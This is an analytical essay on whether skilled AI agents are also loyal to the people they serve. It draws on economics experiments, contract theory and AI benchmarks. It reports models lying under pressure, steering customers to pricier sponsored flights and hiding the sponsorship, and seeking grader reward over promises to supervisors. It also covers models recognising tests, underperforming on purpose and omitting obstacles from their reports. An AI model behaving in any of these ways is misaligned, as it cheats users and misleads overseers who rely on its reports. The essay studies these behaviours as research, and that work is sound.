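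BRAC gained no ability in exchange, since education was similar in all the groups. Deserranno suggests that the women differed too little in education for pay to sort them by it. The job was also new to the villages, so candidates used the pay to guess what it involved. Women shown the high figure were 17% more likely to think that people did the job for money rather than to improve health. In Uganda, unlike in the example above, higher pay drove away committed people because it made the work look less worth caring about.

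### Honesty and official pay

Honesty is a different trait from public spirit, and it is closer to what a buyer of AI services wants from a provider. Hanna and Wang (2017), in *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, measured honesty among students in India who were choosing between government and private employment. According to the 2014 version of the paper, 669 final-year students in Bangalore each rolled a die 42 times in private and were paid more for reporting higher numbers. Nobody could prove that a student had lied about any one roll, but 34% reported totals that fewer than 1% of honest students would reach.

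Students who cheated in the dice game were 6.3% more likely to want a government job. To test whether the game predicted behavior on the job, Hanna and Wang also gave it to 165 government nurses whose attendance Hanna and a co-author had monitored with random checks in an earlier experiment. Nurses with above-median dice totals were 7.1% more likely to be fraudulently absent. Their answers to direct questions about attitudes to bribery predicted neither their absences nor their dice totals. Similarly, a buyer may learn little by asking a provider whether its agent is loyal.

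The link between cheating and wanting a government job was about as strong among able students as among less able ones. Hiring the ablest applicants would therefore not have changed average dishonesty, which suggests that ability and dishonesty were nearly uncorrelated in this group. The researchers did not vary pay, so they could not observe whether a higher wage would attract more honest applicants.

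Barfort, Harmon, Hjorth and Olsen found the opposite pattern of job preferences in Denmark, one of the least corrupt countries in the world (*Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, 2019). They too used a dice game with students, and the more honest students preferred public service. The dishonest students cared more about money and leaned towards better-paid private jobs, so the researchers concluded that higher public wages would attract more dishonest candidates.

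The difference probably depends on what a public job offers besides the wage. In the earlier table, people of middle ability accept a wage of 5 only if the work is worth another 3 to them. Low pay keeps selfish people out if that 3 is the satisfaction of serving the public, as it seems to in Denmark, but keeps honest people out if the 3 comes from bribes. Hanna and Wang make the same theoretical point: able people who choose government work over a higher private salary must value either public service or the opportunity for corruption. Bribes work like the flat commission in the fourth section, which let a disloyal provider accept a fee too low for a loyal one.

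### Two hidden traits that cancel out

A standard test for hidden information in insurance compares the claims of people who bought more cover with those of people who bought less. If customers know things about their own risk that the insurer doesn't, those who bought more cover should be riskier. Amy Finkelstein and Kathleen McGarry showed in *Multiple Dimensions of Private Information* (2006) that this test can fail when customers have two hidden traits.

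Finkelstein and McGarry studied insurance that pays for long-term care, such as a stay in a nursing home. They used a survey that asked older Americans how likely they thought they were to enter a nursing home within five years, and later recorded who did. People who gave higher probabilities were more likely to enter one, even after the researchers accounted for what insurers knew about them. People who gave higher probabilities were also more likely to have insurance. Yet insured people as a group were no more likely to enter a nursing home than uninsured people.

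The second trait was caution. People who took more care of their health or always wore a seat belt were more likely to buy insurance and less likely to need a nursing home. Some customers bought insurance because they expected to use it, and others because they disliked risk. The two groups offset each other, so the standard test detected no private information even though customers had both kinds.

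Buyers' records on guarantees could mislead them in the same way. The guarantee described earlier pays the buyer 100 after a provable failure, for a supplement of 3. If providers decided whether to offer it based on failure rates alone, agents with the guarantee would fail less than 3% of the time and agents without it more than 3%. If a buyer's records instead showed a 6% failure rate both with and without the guarantee, the buyer might conclude that they can learn nothing from a provider's willingness to offer one.

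But half of the guaranteed jobs may have gone to skilled, loyal providers whose agents fail 2% of the time, and half to disloyal providers whose agents fail 10% of the time. The disloyal providers lose 7 per job on the guarantee, but they offer it because a supplier pays them a commission of 10 per job and they are too little known to win any work without the guarantee. Established loyal providers whose agents fail 6% of the time don't need the guarantee to find customers and would lose 3 per job by offering it.

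To find this out, the buyer needs a fact about providers that it did not use when it set the terms, such as whether an audit later found commissions. Among providers without commissions, agents with a guarantee fail 2% of the time and agents without one fail 6% of the time, so the buyer can learn a good deal about these agents from the guarantee. Finkelstein and McGarry's results suggest a more general check. If a fact that was not used to set the terms predicts both who buys cover and who suffers the loss, the two sides have different information, even if cover and losses are unrelated overall.

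A guarantee can also make the provider more careful or, as in the example of vague instructions, the buyer less careful. A difference in failure rates between providers who chose the guarantee and those who declined it may therefore reflect both who chose it and how it changed behaviour. The Zambian experiment separated these effects by giving all recruits the same terms after they had applied. A buyer could similarly announce in advance that a random tenth of jobs will carry the guarantee whatever the provider chose, and then compare the two groups' failure rates on those jobs alone.

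### From people to AI agents

Egorov and Sonin's mechanism requires only that a more skilled agent be better at telling when disloyalty is safe, so it applies even when the agent has no ambition and there is no throne to seize. If a buyer always checks orders above $10,000, a capable agent that favours a supplier can learn the pattern and steer only smaller orders to that supplier, while a clumsy agent steers orders at random and gets caught. Unlike a ruler, who cannot decide when to be vulnerable, the buyer can remove the capable agent's advantage by choosing at random which orders to check. Skill then no longer raises p in the model, and the competent adviser needs as large a reward as one who knows nothing, which is 21 in the example above.

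Zakharov's mechanism applies to the provider more than to the agent. A provider whose agent is in demand loses little when one buyer leaves, so the threat of losing the contract has the least effect on skilled providers. The comparison is weaker when the buyer accounts for much of the provider's revenue or can warn other customers.

The evidence on recruitment carries over less well, because a job applicant arrives with traits that the employer's offer did not create. An AI provider partly designs its agent's traits, so buyers' terms affect which agents providers build and which they put forward. Suppose buyers will pay 4 more per job for proven skill but cannot observe loyalty. Making an agent skilled costs a provider 3 per job, and making it loyal means giving up a commission of 2. Every provider then builds a skilled-disloyal agent. Loyalty no longer varies, so its correlation with skill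 is undefined, and buyers cannot find a loyal provider with any menu of terms. If buyers could verify loyalty and paid 3 more for it, every provider would build a skilled-loyal agent instead. Real providers have less control, since some of an agent's behaviour is an unplanned result of training, but neither outcome could come about so quickly among people.

The other large difference is that AI agents can be copies of one another. The 1,585 applicants whom Ashraf and colleagues studied were separate people, each with their own mixture of ability and public spirit. If 1,585 shopping agents ran on the same model with the same instructions, testing all of them would reveal little more about the correlation between skill and loyalty than testing one. The number of independent observations is closer to the number of models and providers, which may be very small.

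A correlation based on so few cases can change suddenly. Suppose four models, one of each type, share a market equally, so that φ is 0 and half of the skilled agents are loyal. If the provider of the skilled-disloyal model ends its deals with suppliers and the model becomes loyal to its buyers, φ rises to 0.58 and every skilled agent is loyal. A buyer who relied on last year's figures would still expect half of the skilled agents to be disloyal.

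## Skill and loyalty in current AI models

Researchers have tested AI models for behaviours that resemble loyalty, such as staying honest under pressure or recommending a cheap product over a sponsored one. It is still unclear whether more skilled models are more or less loyal. In a comparison of 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to lie more. In a test of sponsored recommendations, larger and newer models treated customers much better than their predecessors in two model families, slightly better in a third and worse in four others.

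### Which agents to compare

How skill and loyalty are correlated depends partly on which agents one compares. This year's models could be more loyal than last year's even if the most skilled model now on sale is no more loyal than its rivals. Providers also earn money in different ways. Some take commissions or sell advertising, while others rely on subscriptions, so those with the most skilled agents may have more or less reason than others to steer their customers.

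These correlations can have opposite signs, as an invented example with two providers shows.

| Year | Provider | Skill score | Jobs on which the agent served the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | A | 40 | 70% |
| 2025 | B | 50 | 60% |
| 2026 | A | 80 | 90% |
| 2026 | B | 90 | 80% |

Both providers' agents became more skilled and more loyal, and the correlation across all four agents is 0.76. But in each year the more skilled agent was the less loyal one. A buyer in 2026 who relied on the 0.76 correlation to choose between the agents in the last two rows would wrongly expect B's agent to be more loyal. The buyer needs to know how skill and loyalty are related among the models now on sale and among the providers that offer them. The trend across generations is more useful for guessing what next year's agents will be like.

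### Honesty and accuracy

A model can make a false statement because it doesn't know the truth or because it is lying. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, distinguished the two using about 1,500 test cases. They put the model in a situation that rewarded a false answer, such as drafting a press statement, then asked it about the same fact several times without that pressure to establish what it believed. They counted a statement as a lie if it contradicted the model's belief, and measured accuracy separately by comparing the belief with the truth.

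Across 27 models from five families, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). A rank correlation uses only the order of the models on each measure. Among ten widely used models, the share of cases in which the model lied ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2.

If computing power and honesty follow a joint normal distribution and the models are split at the median of each, a rank correlation of −0.60 corresponds to a φ of about −0.42, which is roughly comparable to the φ in the second section. Only 29% of the models in the upper half for computing power would also be in the upper half for honesty. Given the second section's values for the four types, a buyer who treated computing power as skill and honesty as loyalty would prefer the less skilled model.

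Some of the negative correlation between capability and honesty could come from how the benchmark counts lies, even if knowledge has no effect on the willingness to lie. A model with no consistent belief has nothing to contradict, so Ren and colleagues do not count its answer as a lie. Suppose two models each lie in half of the cases in which they hold a belief. If the weaker model holds a belief in 60% of cases and the stronger one in 90%, the weaker model lies in 30% of all cases and the stronger one in 45%.

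Honesty is also an imperfect substitute for loyalty. In some of the test cases the model lies to its user, but in others it writes something that could deceive other people. An agent that tells a supplier about a nonexistent rival offer is dishonest, but it may be serving its buyer. The 27 models also come from different dates and companies, so the figure mixes the comparisons that the invented example kept apart. Ren and colleagues attribute high honesty scores more to developers' design choices and fine-tuning than to capability.

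Older tests tended to suggest that more skilled models are also more loyal. TruthfulQA, for example, uses questions likely to draw out popular misconceptions. Larger models did worse on it at first because they had learned more of the misconceptions, but even larger ones later did better. Developers have presented high scores on such tests as evidence of honesty, although a model can earn them just by knowing more. In 2024, Ren and colleagues named this practice safetywashing. A buyer who used such a score to measure loyalty would find a positive correlation with skill, but only because both measures reflect skill.

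### Recommendations when a sponsor pays

Wu, Liu and colleagues ran a test much closer to the commissions in the earlier sections (*Ads in AI Chatbots?*, 2026). They asked 23 models to act as the assistant on a flight-booking website and help a customer get from New York to Mumbai. One flight cost $500 to $699. The other had a similar schedule but cost $1,200 to $1,500, and its airline sponsored the website. The instructions encouraged but did not require the assistant to favour sponsors.

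Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. A model that does this is following its operator's suggestion, but it is disloyal to the customer by the definition used here, whatever its reasons.

The trend across generations differed between companies. When the models reasoned before answering, successive Claude models recommended the sponsored flight to poorer customers 64%, 35% and 0% of the time. For successive Grok models, the rate rose from 28% to 89%. Gemini models improved much as Claude did, GPT models improved slightly, and Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama models got worse. Wu and colleagues describe these as effects of scale, but their comparisons combine larger models with newer ones.

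Models that different companies offered at about the same time differed by up to a factor of three in how often they sided with a sponsor. Averaged over all conditions, Claude Opus 4.5 recommended the sponsored flight 28% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 37%, GPT-5.1 50% and Grok-4.1 Fast 83%. The study has no common measure of skill, so it cannot give a correlation between skill and loyalty for these models.

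The models also rank differently depending on how loyalty is measured. In further experiments, a customer asked to book a particular flight, asked for help with a maths problem, or said they were short of money.

| Behaviour | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Grok-4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends the expensive sponsored flight | 28% | 50% | 83% |
| Conceals the sponsorship when it brings up a sponsored flight unasked | 98% | 89% | 35–38% |
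| Promotes a sponsored study service alongside its own solution | 25% | 0% | 47% |
| Suggests a sponsored payday lender | 0–1% | 71% | over 60% |

Claude Opus 4.5 scores best on two of these measures and worst on another. A buyer who ranked the models by how openly they disclosed sponsors would choose Grok-4.1 Fast, even though it steered customers most often. Whatever the models' true skill, the correlation between skill and loyalty could be positive or negative depending on which measure a researcher used for loyalty.

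Wu and colleagues also told the models that the website would earn a commission of 1%, 10% or 20%. The size of the commission had no consistent effect, though most models took account of the customer's wealth. In the earlier sections, a larger commission gave a provider more reason to steer. These results suggest that the commission matters mainly by influencing the provider, which decides what to tell the model.

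A replication found no clear relation between size and loyalty. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments on ten models with downloadable weights and two from OpenAI. The rate of sponsored recommendations ranged from 17% for Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B, both fairly small models. The rate for the much larger gpt-oss-120b was 48%. Among the seven models whose names include their size, the rank correlation between size and sponsored recommendations is about 0.29, which could easily be chance with so few models.

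### One model, several types

In the theory from the earlier sections, each agent has a fixed type, but the same model can behave like different types in different conditions. Claude Opus 4.5 never recommended the sponsored flight when it used extended thinking. Its average rate across both settings was 28%, which implies a rate of roughly 56% without extended thinking. A provider that turned this feature off to save money would make its agent less loyal without changing the model.

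Loyalty also varied with the customer. Across all the models, customers with jobs such as neurosurgeon or law-firm partner got the sponsored recommendation 64% of the time, compared with 49% for customers with jobs such as warehouse worker. For Gemini 3 Pro, the gap was 57 percentage points. A score measured on one group of customers may therefore be a poor predictor of how the agent would treat another.

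Instructions had large and sometimes perverse effects. When Wu and colleagues added an instruction to act only in the customer's interest, many models recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini still often recommended it more than 90% of the time. A request from the customer worked better in the replication. When Maier and colleagues had the customer first ask for a neutral comparison table, sponsored recommendations fell from 47% to 1% among the ten open models and from 53% to zero for the two from OpenAI. The table puts the two prices side by side, which leaves the agent much less room to steer the customer, but it would not help if the agent left out the cheaper flight.

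### Agents that buy and bargain

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded real possessions on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. Each employee had a budget of $100 and told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents then negotiated without further human input. In the round that counted, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

Anthropic ran the market four times. In two of the runs, it randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more and bought it for $2.45 less. The average price was about $20. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken bicycle for $65 and a Haiku agent sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

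The participants barely noticed the difference between the models. On a seven-point fairness scale, they rated deals by Opus 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus. A split at least that favourable to Opus would happen 17% of the time if people chose at random.

Project Deal measures skill but not loyalty, since nobody paid the agents to favour anyone, so it cannot show whether Opus is more loyal than Haiku. It does support an assumption behind the packaging example, that buyers can't tell a disloyal agent from an unskilled one by the price. An Opus agent that secretly gave $2.45 back to the seller on each purchase would have looked much like a loyal Haiku agent, and users did not notice the real gap of that size between the two models.

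*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is an open-source simulation, developed at Microsoft, of a market where agents for consumers and businesses search, ask questions and transact. It measures how much consumers gain and how vulnerable their agents are to manipulation. Consumer gains are close to a measure of skill, but resistance to manipulation is only one part of loyalty, since an agent could be hard to manipulate and still favour a supplier that pays its provider. To study that kind of disloyalty in such a market, a researcher could randomly instruct some of the agents running on each model to favour certain sellers, and measure how much their users lost.

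### How training can link skill and loyalty

Developers improve models with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, an automated grader scores each attempt, and training makes the kinds of output that scored well more likely. This can change traits that the grader does not look for. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses the effect with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, when outputs multiply in proportion to their reward, the formula is

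change in the average trait = covariance of trait and reward / average reward.

Suppose a shopping agent in training sounds more certain than it should in half of its recommendations. The grader approves 60% of these and 40% of the others. The covariance between overconfidence and approval is 0.05 and the average reward is 0.5, so the share of overconfident recommendations rises by 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1, from 50% to 60%. The developer never asked for overconfidence, but it spread because it was correlated with something the grader liked.

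In experiments with very simple models, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* confirms that traits correlated with reward become more common and negatively correlated traits become rarer. Training could therefore push the correlation between skill and loyalty either way. Skill and loyalty will grow together if training rewards serving the customer well, but the model will become more skilled and less loyal if training rewards impressing the grader at the customer's expense.

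Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found signs of the second pattern in OpenAI's o3. They studied versions saved at different points in a training run that was aimed at capability and included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents stated that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other's stated the reverse. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

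| Version of o3 | Kept the promise if documents said the grader rewards honesty | Kept the promise if documents said the grader rewards finishing the task |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 76% | 60% |
| Late in training | 91% | 13% |

The later version was more trustworthy than the earlier one in the left column but far less trustworthy in the right column. Whether honesty rose or fell with training depended on what the model had learned about its grader. A buyer whose test obviously rewards honesty would see only the results in the left column and conclude that loyalty had improved with skill.

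The promise test compares just two versions, but across 14 coding tests, the model increasingly followed the grader's preferences as training went on when they conflicted with those of users or developers. Its choices changed comparatively little when the conflict was between other parties. In a separate experiment, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

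Alexander Meinke, one of the researchers, warns against confusing reward-seeking with cheating in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026). He writes that a model that seeks reward may decide not to cheat because a grader would probably catch it. It then does what its developers want, but for the wrong reason. A shopping agent like this could serve its buyer faithfully for as long as it expected someone to check. If it came to treat its provider's commission income as the score, it might stop serving the buyer faithfully.

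The effect does not appear in every model. The blog post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training. The later version did not side with the grader more than the earlier one did. Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow, or it may have differed from o3's in some other important way.

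Varied training is one possible cause of reward-seeking. Suppose a model trains on ten kinds of task in equal amounts. A habit that helps with only one kind gets a tenth of the reinforcement, while the strategy of working out what the grader wants can help with all ten. *Physics of RL*, a mathematical toy model, predicts that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In the toy model, even a strategy that is very rare at the start can come to dominate if the training is varied enough.

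*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a more general framework. Its method, Trait Selection Decomposition, separately measures each pressure in training that makes a trait more or less common. A developer could use these measurements to find out why a model had become less loyal and change that part of the training, instead of training against the symptoms. The framework explains how skill and loyalty can become correlated within one training run, but not how correlated they are across finished products, which also depends on what each developer does after that run.

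Developers can reinforce loyalty as well. OpenAI built a set of realistic conversations that test traits such as honesty and openness to correction, and trained a model on a small amount of this data. It reports evidence that this training can improve models' behavior more broadly. If the companies with the most skilled models also did the most of this training, skill and loyalty could be positively correlated across the models on the market, even though training for capability alone had the opposite effect.

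Results for newer models are mixed. In its November 2026 announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported that the two models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests. They took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. A shopping agent with that habit might present the best offer it found without mentioning that it couldn't open the cheapest seller's website.

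More skill can also make existing disloyalty more dangerous without making it more common. In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training.

### How the provider earns its money

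A travel website may build its agent on another company's model. The website decides whether to take commissions and what to tell the model, and the model may or may not follow those instructions, so the buyer's treatment depends on both the website and the model. Wu and colleagues gave every model the same instructions, so their results show how models respond to a provider that wants to steer customers, but not which providers want to.

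Suppose one website has sponsors for 70% of its searches and uses a model that favours the sponsor 28% of the time. It steers about 20% of its customers. Another website has sponsors for only 30% of its searches, but its model favours the sponsor 83% of the time, so it steers about 25%. A buyer who looked only at the model, or only at the share of searches with sponsors, would overestimate the difference between the two websites.

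Providers' business models can create a correlation between skill and loyalty even if the underlying AI models are all equally loyal. Imagine 100 providers, half with an expensive, skilled model and half with a cheap, unskilled one, where an agent is disloyal only if its provider takes commissions, and always is in that case. If 35 of the providers with the expensive model take commissions to pay for it, and only 15 of the others do, φ is −0.4 and only 30% of the skilled agents are loyal. If the providers with the expensive model can charge customers directly, those two numbers might be swapped, and φ would be 0.4.

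Advertising is already spreading among the largest AI services. Maier and colleagues note that Google began showing ads in its AI Overviews on desktop computers in May 2025 and had extended them to eleven more countries by December. OpenAI started a trial of ads in ChatGPT in January 2026, which reportedly reached annualised revenue of about $100 million within six weeks. An ad next to an answer need not affect it. But these companies have some of the most skilled models, so if advertising begins to shape recommendations, it could lower the correlation between skill and loyalty quite quickly.

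None of these studies compared commission-funded with subscription-funded agents on real customers. A buyer can at least ask how a provider earns money, which is easier than finding out how a model would behave under every instruction the provider might give it.

### How far to trust the numbers

Agents built on the same model are not independent observations, and neither are models from the same company, because they share data, training methods and policies. A correlation of −0.60 would be very unlikely to arise by chance if the 27 models in the honesty benchmark were independent. But if each of the five families counted as one observation, an ordinary correlation would have to be stronger than about −0.88 to pass the usual test of statistical significance. With the seven families in the flight experiment, it would have to be stronger than about 0.75 in either direction.

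Small technical choices can also change results substantially. When Maier and colleagues first tried to reproduce the flight experiment from its written description, the model that judged the answers ran out of space before it reached a verdict, so the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7%, while the original results implied about 65%. Another error made models appear to conceal sponsorship 3% of the time instead of about 96%. Even after corrections, GPT-4o's rate of sponsored recommendations was 45%, below the 71% they inferred from the original study. They suggest that OpenAI had changed the model in the meantime.

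Models may also recognise a test. Højmark and colleagues show an example in which GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between a grader and a user as a trap, and wrote the code the user would prefer. They used fine-tuning to change what the models had learned about the grader, rather than just stating it in the prompt, partly to avoid this reaction. More capable models also tend to be better at evading oversight.

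Recognising tests in this way would make skilled models look more loyal than they are. Suppose two agents each steer half of their real customers towards a sponsor. The less skilled agent does the same in tests. The more skilled agent recognises half of the tests and serves the customer faithfully in those, so it steers only 25% of test customers. The buyer would see a positive correlation between skill and loyalty where there is none. If the more skilled agent also deliberately underperformed on skill tests, it would look less skilled than it is, which could hide this false correlation.

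## Choosing an agent when the correlation is unknown

With so few independent models to compare, a buyer may have no reliable estimate of the correlation between skill and loyalty. Knowing how common each trait is can sometimes be enough to choose an agent. Suppose 80% of agents are skilled and 80% are loyal. The worst case for hiring a skilled agent is that every disloyal agent is skilled, which makes a quarter of the skilled agents disloyal. Even then, using the second section's values for the four types, a skilled agent is worth 8 on average and an unskilled one 6. The gap is larger under any other correlation, so the buyer can hire a skilled agent without estimating φ.

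If half of all agents are skilled and half are loyal, the correlation φ could be anything from −1 to 1. The buyer should then prefer a skilled agent when φ is above −0.2 and an unskilled one when it is below. A rough estimate of φ is enough if every value the buyer considers plausible is on the same side of −0.2.

### A range that includes the threshold

Suppose the buyer thinks φ could be anywhere from −0.5 to 0.3.

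| Choice | Value if φ = −0.5 | Value if φ = 0.3 | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled agent | 4.0 | 7.2 | 4.0 |
| Unskilled agent | 5.5 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Skilled agent for one job in five, unskilled for the rest | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

A buyer who wants the highest expected value needs to estimate only the average of φ, because each agent's value is linear in φ. If the two ends of the range are equally likely, the average is −0.1 and the buyer should hire the skilled agent, whose expected value is 5.6 versus 5.1.

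In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) develop this kind of reasoning for a person who is unsure of both an AI's values and its abilities. They find that a person should let an AI decide everything only if its values are almost identical to their own, but that a capable AI can be worth using for a particular kind of task even if its values differ considerably. They add that a more capable AI encounters different problems, such as high-stakes automated negotiations that a person would never have entered. The buyer should therefore judge a skilled agent on the deals it would enter.

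A buyer who doesn't trust any probabilities for φ may prefer a guarantee. An unskilled agent guarantees more than a skilled one, but the buyer does better still by giving a fifth of its jobs to skilled agents and the rest to unskilled ones. Its average value is then

0.2 × (6 + 4φ) + 0.8 × (5 − φ) = 5.2,

whatever φ is. No other split guarantees more, because at φ = −0.2 both kinds of agent are worth 5.2 and every split therefore gives 5.2.

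If the two ends of the range are equally likely, this guarantee lowers the buyer's expected payoff by 0.4 per job compared with always hiring skilled agents. If the buyer could find out which end is correct, it would hire unskilled agents when the correlation is −0.5 and skilled agents when it is 0.3. Its average payoff would then be 6.35 per job, 0.75 more than the most it can expect without knowing.

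### A separate menu for each trait

Carroll (2016), in *Robustness and Separation in Multidimensional Screening*, models a seller who knows how each of a customer's traits is distributed but not how the traits are related. The seller judges each menu by its average profit under the least favourable joint distribution, and looks for the menu where that profit is highest. Customers can pay money, and their benefit is a sum of separate parts, each depending on one trait and one contract term. For example, what a customer would pay for one good does not depend on whether they also get another.

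Under these assumptions, no menu guarantees more than the seller would earn by designing the best menu for each trait separately. The result does not require single crossing, so preferences within each part can take any form.

A seller might offer two goods that cost nothing to make, each worth 1 to half of the customers and 2 to the other half. The seller earns 1 per customer from each good, whether it charges 1 and sells to everyone or charges 2 and sells to half. If it instead sold the goods only as a bundle priced at 3, everyone would buy except the customers who value both goods at 1. They make up (1 + φ)/4 of the market, where φ is now the correlation between the two values.

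| φ | Revenue per customer from separate prices | Revenue per customer from the bundle |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 3.00 |
| 0 | 2 | 2.25 |
| 1/3 | 2 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.50 |

A seller should offer the bundle if they know that φ is below 1/3. If they know nothing about φ, the bundle could earn them only 1.50, while pricing the goods separately guarantees 2.

### Why no other menu guarantees more

Separate menus earn the same profit at any correlation, but that alone doesn't make them the best choice, because another menu's profit might vary and still always be higher. Carroll rules this out by constructing a joint distribution under which no menu earns more than separate ones. The correlation of −0.2 played the same role in the choice between skilled and unskilled agents.

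In the example with two goods, perfect positive correlation is such a distribution. Each customer values both goods equally, so selling the two is like selling one good twice, and the seller can earn at most 2. Independent values would not work, because the seller could then earn 2.25 by selling the goods as a bundle.

Perfect positive correlation does not always limit the seller to what separate prices earn either. Suppose the first good is again worth 1 or 2 with equal probability, while the second is worth 2, 3 or 4 with probabilities 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2. Separate prices earn at most 1 + 2 = 3 per customer on average. If customers who value one good more also value the other more, there are three types, with values (1, 2), (1, 3) and (2, 4). The seller could charge 1 for the first good, 3 for the second and 5 for both. If indifferent customers choose the option that earns the seller most,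 the first type buys the first good, the second type buys the second good and the third type buys both, so the seller earns an average of 3.33.

Carroll's distribution for this case spreads customers over all six combinations of values.

| Value of the first good | Second good worth 2 | Second good worth 3 | Second good worth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 10% | 15% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 6.7% | 35% |

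The distribution of values for each good is the same as before, but the menu that earned 3.33 now earns 2.90. For example, some customers who value the first good at 2 now buy it alone for 1 because they don't value the second enough to pay 5 for both.

The general construction uses virtual values. A type's virtual value for a product is what the product is worth to that type, minus the rents the seller must leave other types so that they don't imitate it. The best menu gives each type the product with the highest virtual value for that type. Carroll chooses the joint distribution so that the virtual value of any combination of products is the sum of the virtual values of its parts. The seller then maximises the total by maximising each part, which is what separate menus do.

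Carroll proves that such a distribution always exists by using an imaginary random process. Each trait jumps among its possible values independently of the others, and occasionally all the traits restart together. The share of time the process spends at each combination of values is that combination's probability in the joint distribution.

Knowing that the correlation is not positive may not change which prices give the best guarantee. Carroll generated 1,000 random pairs of goods with values from 1 to 5 and assumed the seller knew that the two values were not positively correlated. Separate prices still gave the best guarantee in 975 cases. The same knowledge would change the answer in the first example, where the bundle earns at least 2.25 if φ is zero or less. Each good in that example has only two possible values, so φ determines the whole joint distribution. With five possible values,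 the values can be negatively correlated overall but positively correlated among the customers whose decisions depend on the price.

### Where AI agents do not fit

A buyer of AI services could imitate separate menus with two price lists, one for work and one for inspections. As before, a unit of work costs a skilled provider 2 and an unskilled one 4, and an inspection costs a loyal provider 1 and a disloyal one 3. The buyer offers to pay 4 for one unit of work or 8 for three, and 2 more if the provider also accepts two inspections. Skilled providers take the larger job and loyal ones accept the inspections, so each of the four types makes a different choice. If half of the providers are skilled and half are loyal, the buyer pays 7 on average, regardless of how skill and loyalty are correlated.

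The correlation does affect what the buyer gets for this money. If φ is −0.6, four in five of the large jobs go to disloyal providers. The buyer can identify these providers because they refuse inspections, but with separate price lists it cannot reserve the large job for providers that accept them. This would not matter to Carroll's seller, who cares about payments and production costs but not about who the customer is.

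The harm done by skilled-disloyal agents also violates the assumption that benefits add up. If skill added 4 to an agent's value whether or not the agent was loyal, the four types would be worth 10, 6, 6 and 2, and an agent hired at random would be worth 6 on average at any correlation. With the original values, under which skill makes a disloyal agent more harmful, an agent hired at random is worth 5.5 + 1.5φ on average. Carroll notes that when customers' benefits do not add up, the best menu's profit can depend on the joint distribution.

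If no contract term, such as a right to inspect, affects loyal and disloyal agents differently, the best menu for screening loyalty separately contains only one contract. Carroll's result then implies that the principal should screen for skill and accept whatever loyalty comes with it.

*Knowledge-Based Mechanisms* (2026) extends Carroll's result to a wider class of problems and gives an example of why the result depends on being able to transfer money. Separate treatment may therefore not give the best guarantee to a buyer who can only grant or withhold permissions, as with the spending caps in the third section.

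### When the correlation is almost perfect

A buyer may have good reason to think that skill and loyalty nearly always go together. In *Screening Frontiers*, Yang studies a seller whose customers can be ranked so that those higher up value every product more. Yang shows that the seller can often find the best menu from the demand for each product sold alone. Every product left off this menu has lower demand than some product on it, and its demand also responds less to price. The seller doesn't need to know how customers' values for different products are related, beyond rising together.

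Yang also proves that the seller's loss from using this menu, compared with the optimal menu, approaches zero as the joint distribution approaches perfect positive correlation. The theorem does not give a general figure for how close the distribution must be to keep the loss below a given level.

"Close" here means that every customer has nearly the same values as some customer in the perfectly correlated market. Many customers can therefore deviate slightly, but even a few complete exceptions violate the condition. In a market where φ is 0.9, 2.5% of agents are skilled but disloyal and another 2.5% are unskilled but loyal. If skill and loyalty determine the costs of different contract terms, the theorem doesn't cover this market, despite the high correlation.

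At φ = 0.9, one skilled agent in twenty is disloyal and worth 8 less than a loyal skilled agent, so disloyalty lowers the average value of a skilled agent by 0.4. A buyer could accept that loss for routine purchases, but not for a job in which one disloyal agent could bankrupt the buyer.

### Limiting what the agent can influence

A buyer can limit the harm a disloyal agent could do instead of trying to sort agents. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies a designer who doesn't know whether an AI is loyal and decides how much information to give it.

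Suppose a hospital knows that 25% of its patients need a risky treatment but not which ones. Treating a patient who needs it has a value of 1, and treating one who doesn't has a value of −1. The hospital tells the AI which patients have a certain attribute and asks how the attribute relates to the need for treatment. The hospital then treats every group in which the AI reports that at least half of the patients need treatment. A loyal AI reports the truth, while a disloyal AI tries to do as much harm as possible. However, the hospital would notice if the disloyal AI's report didn't match the known overall rate of 25%.

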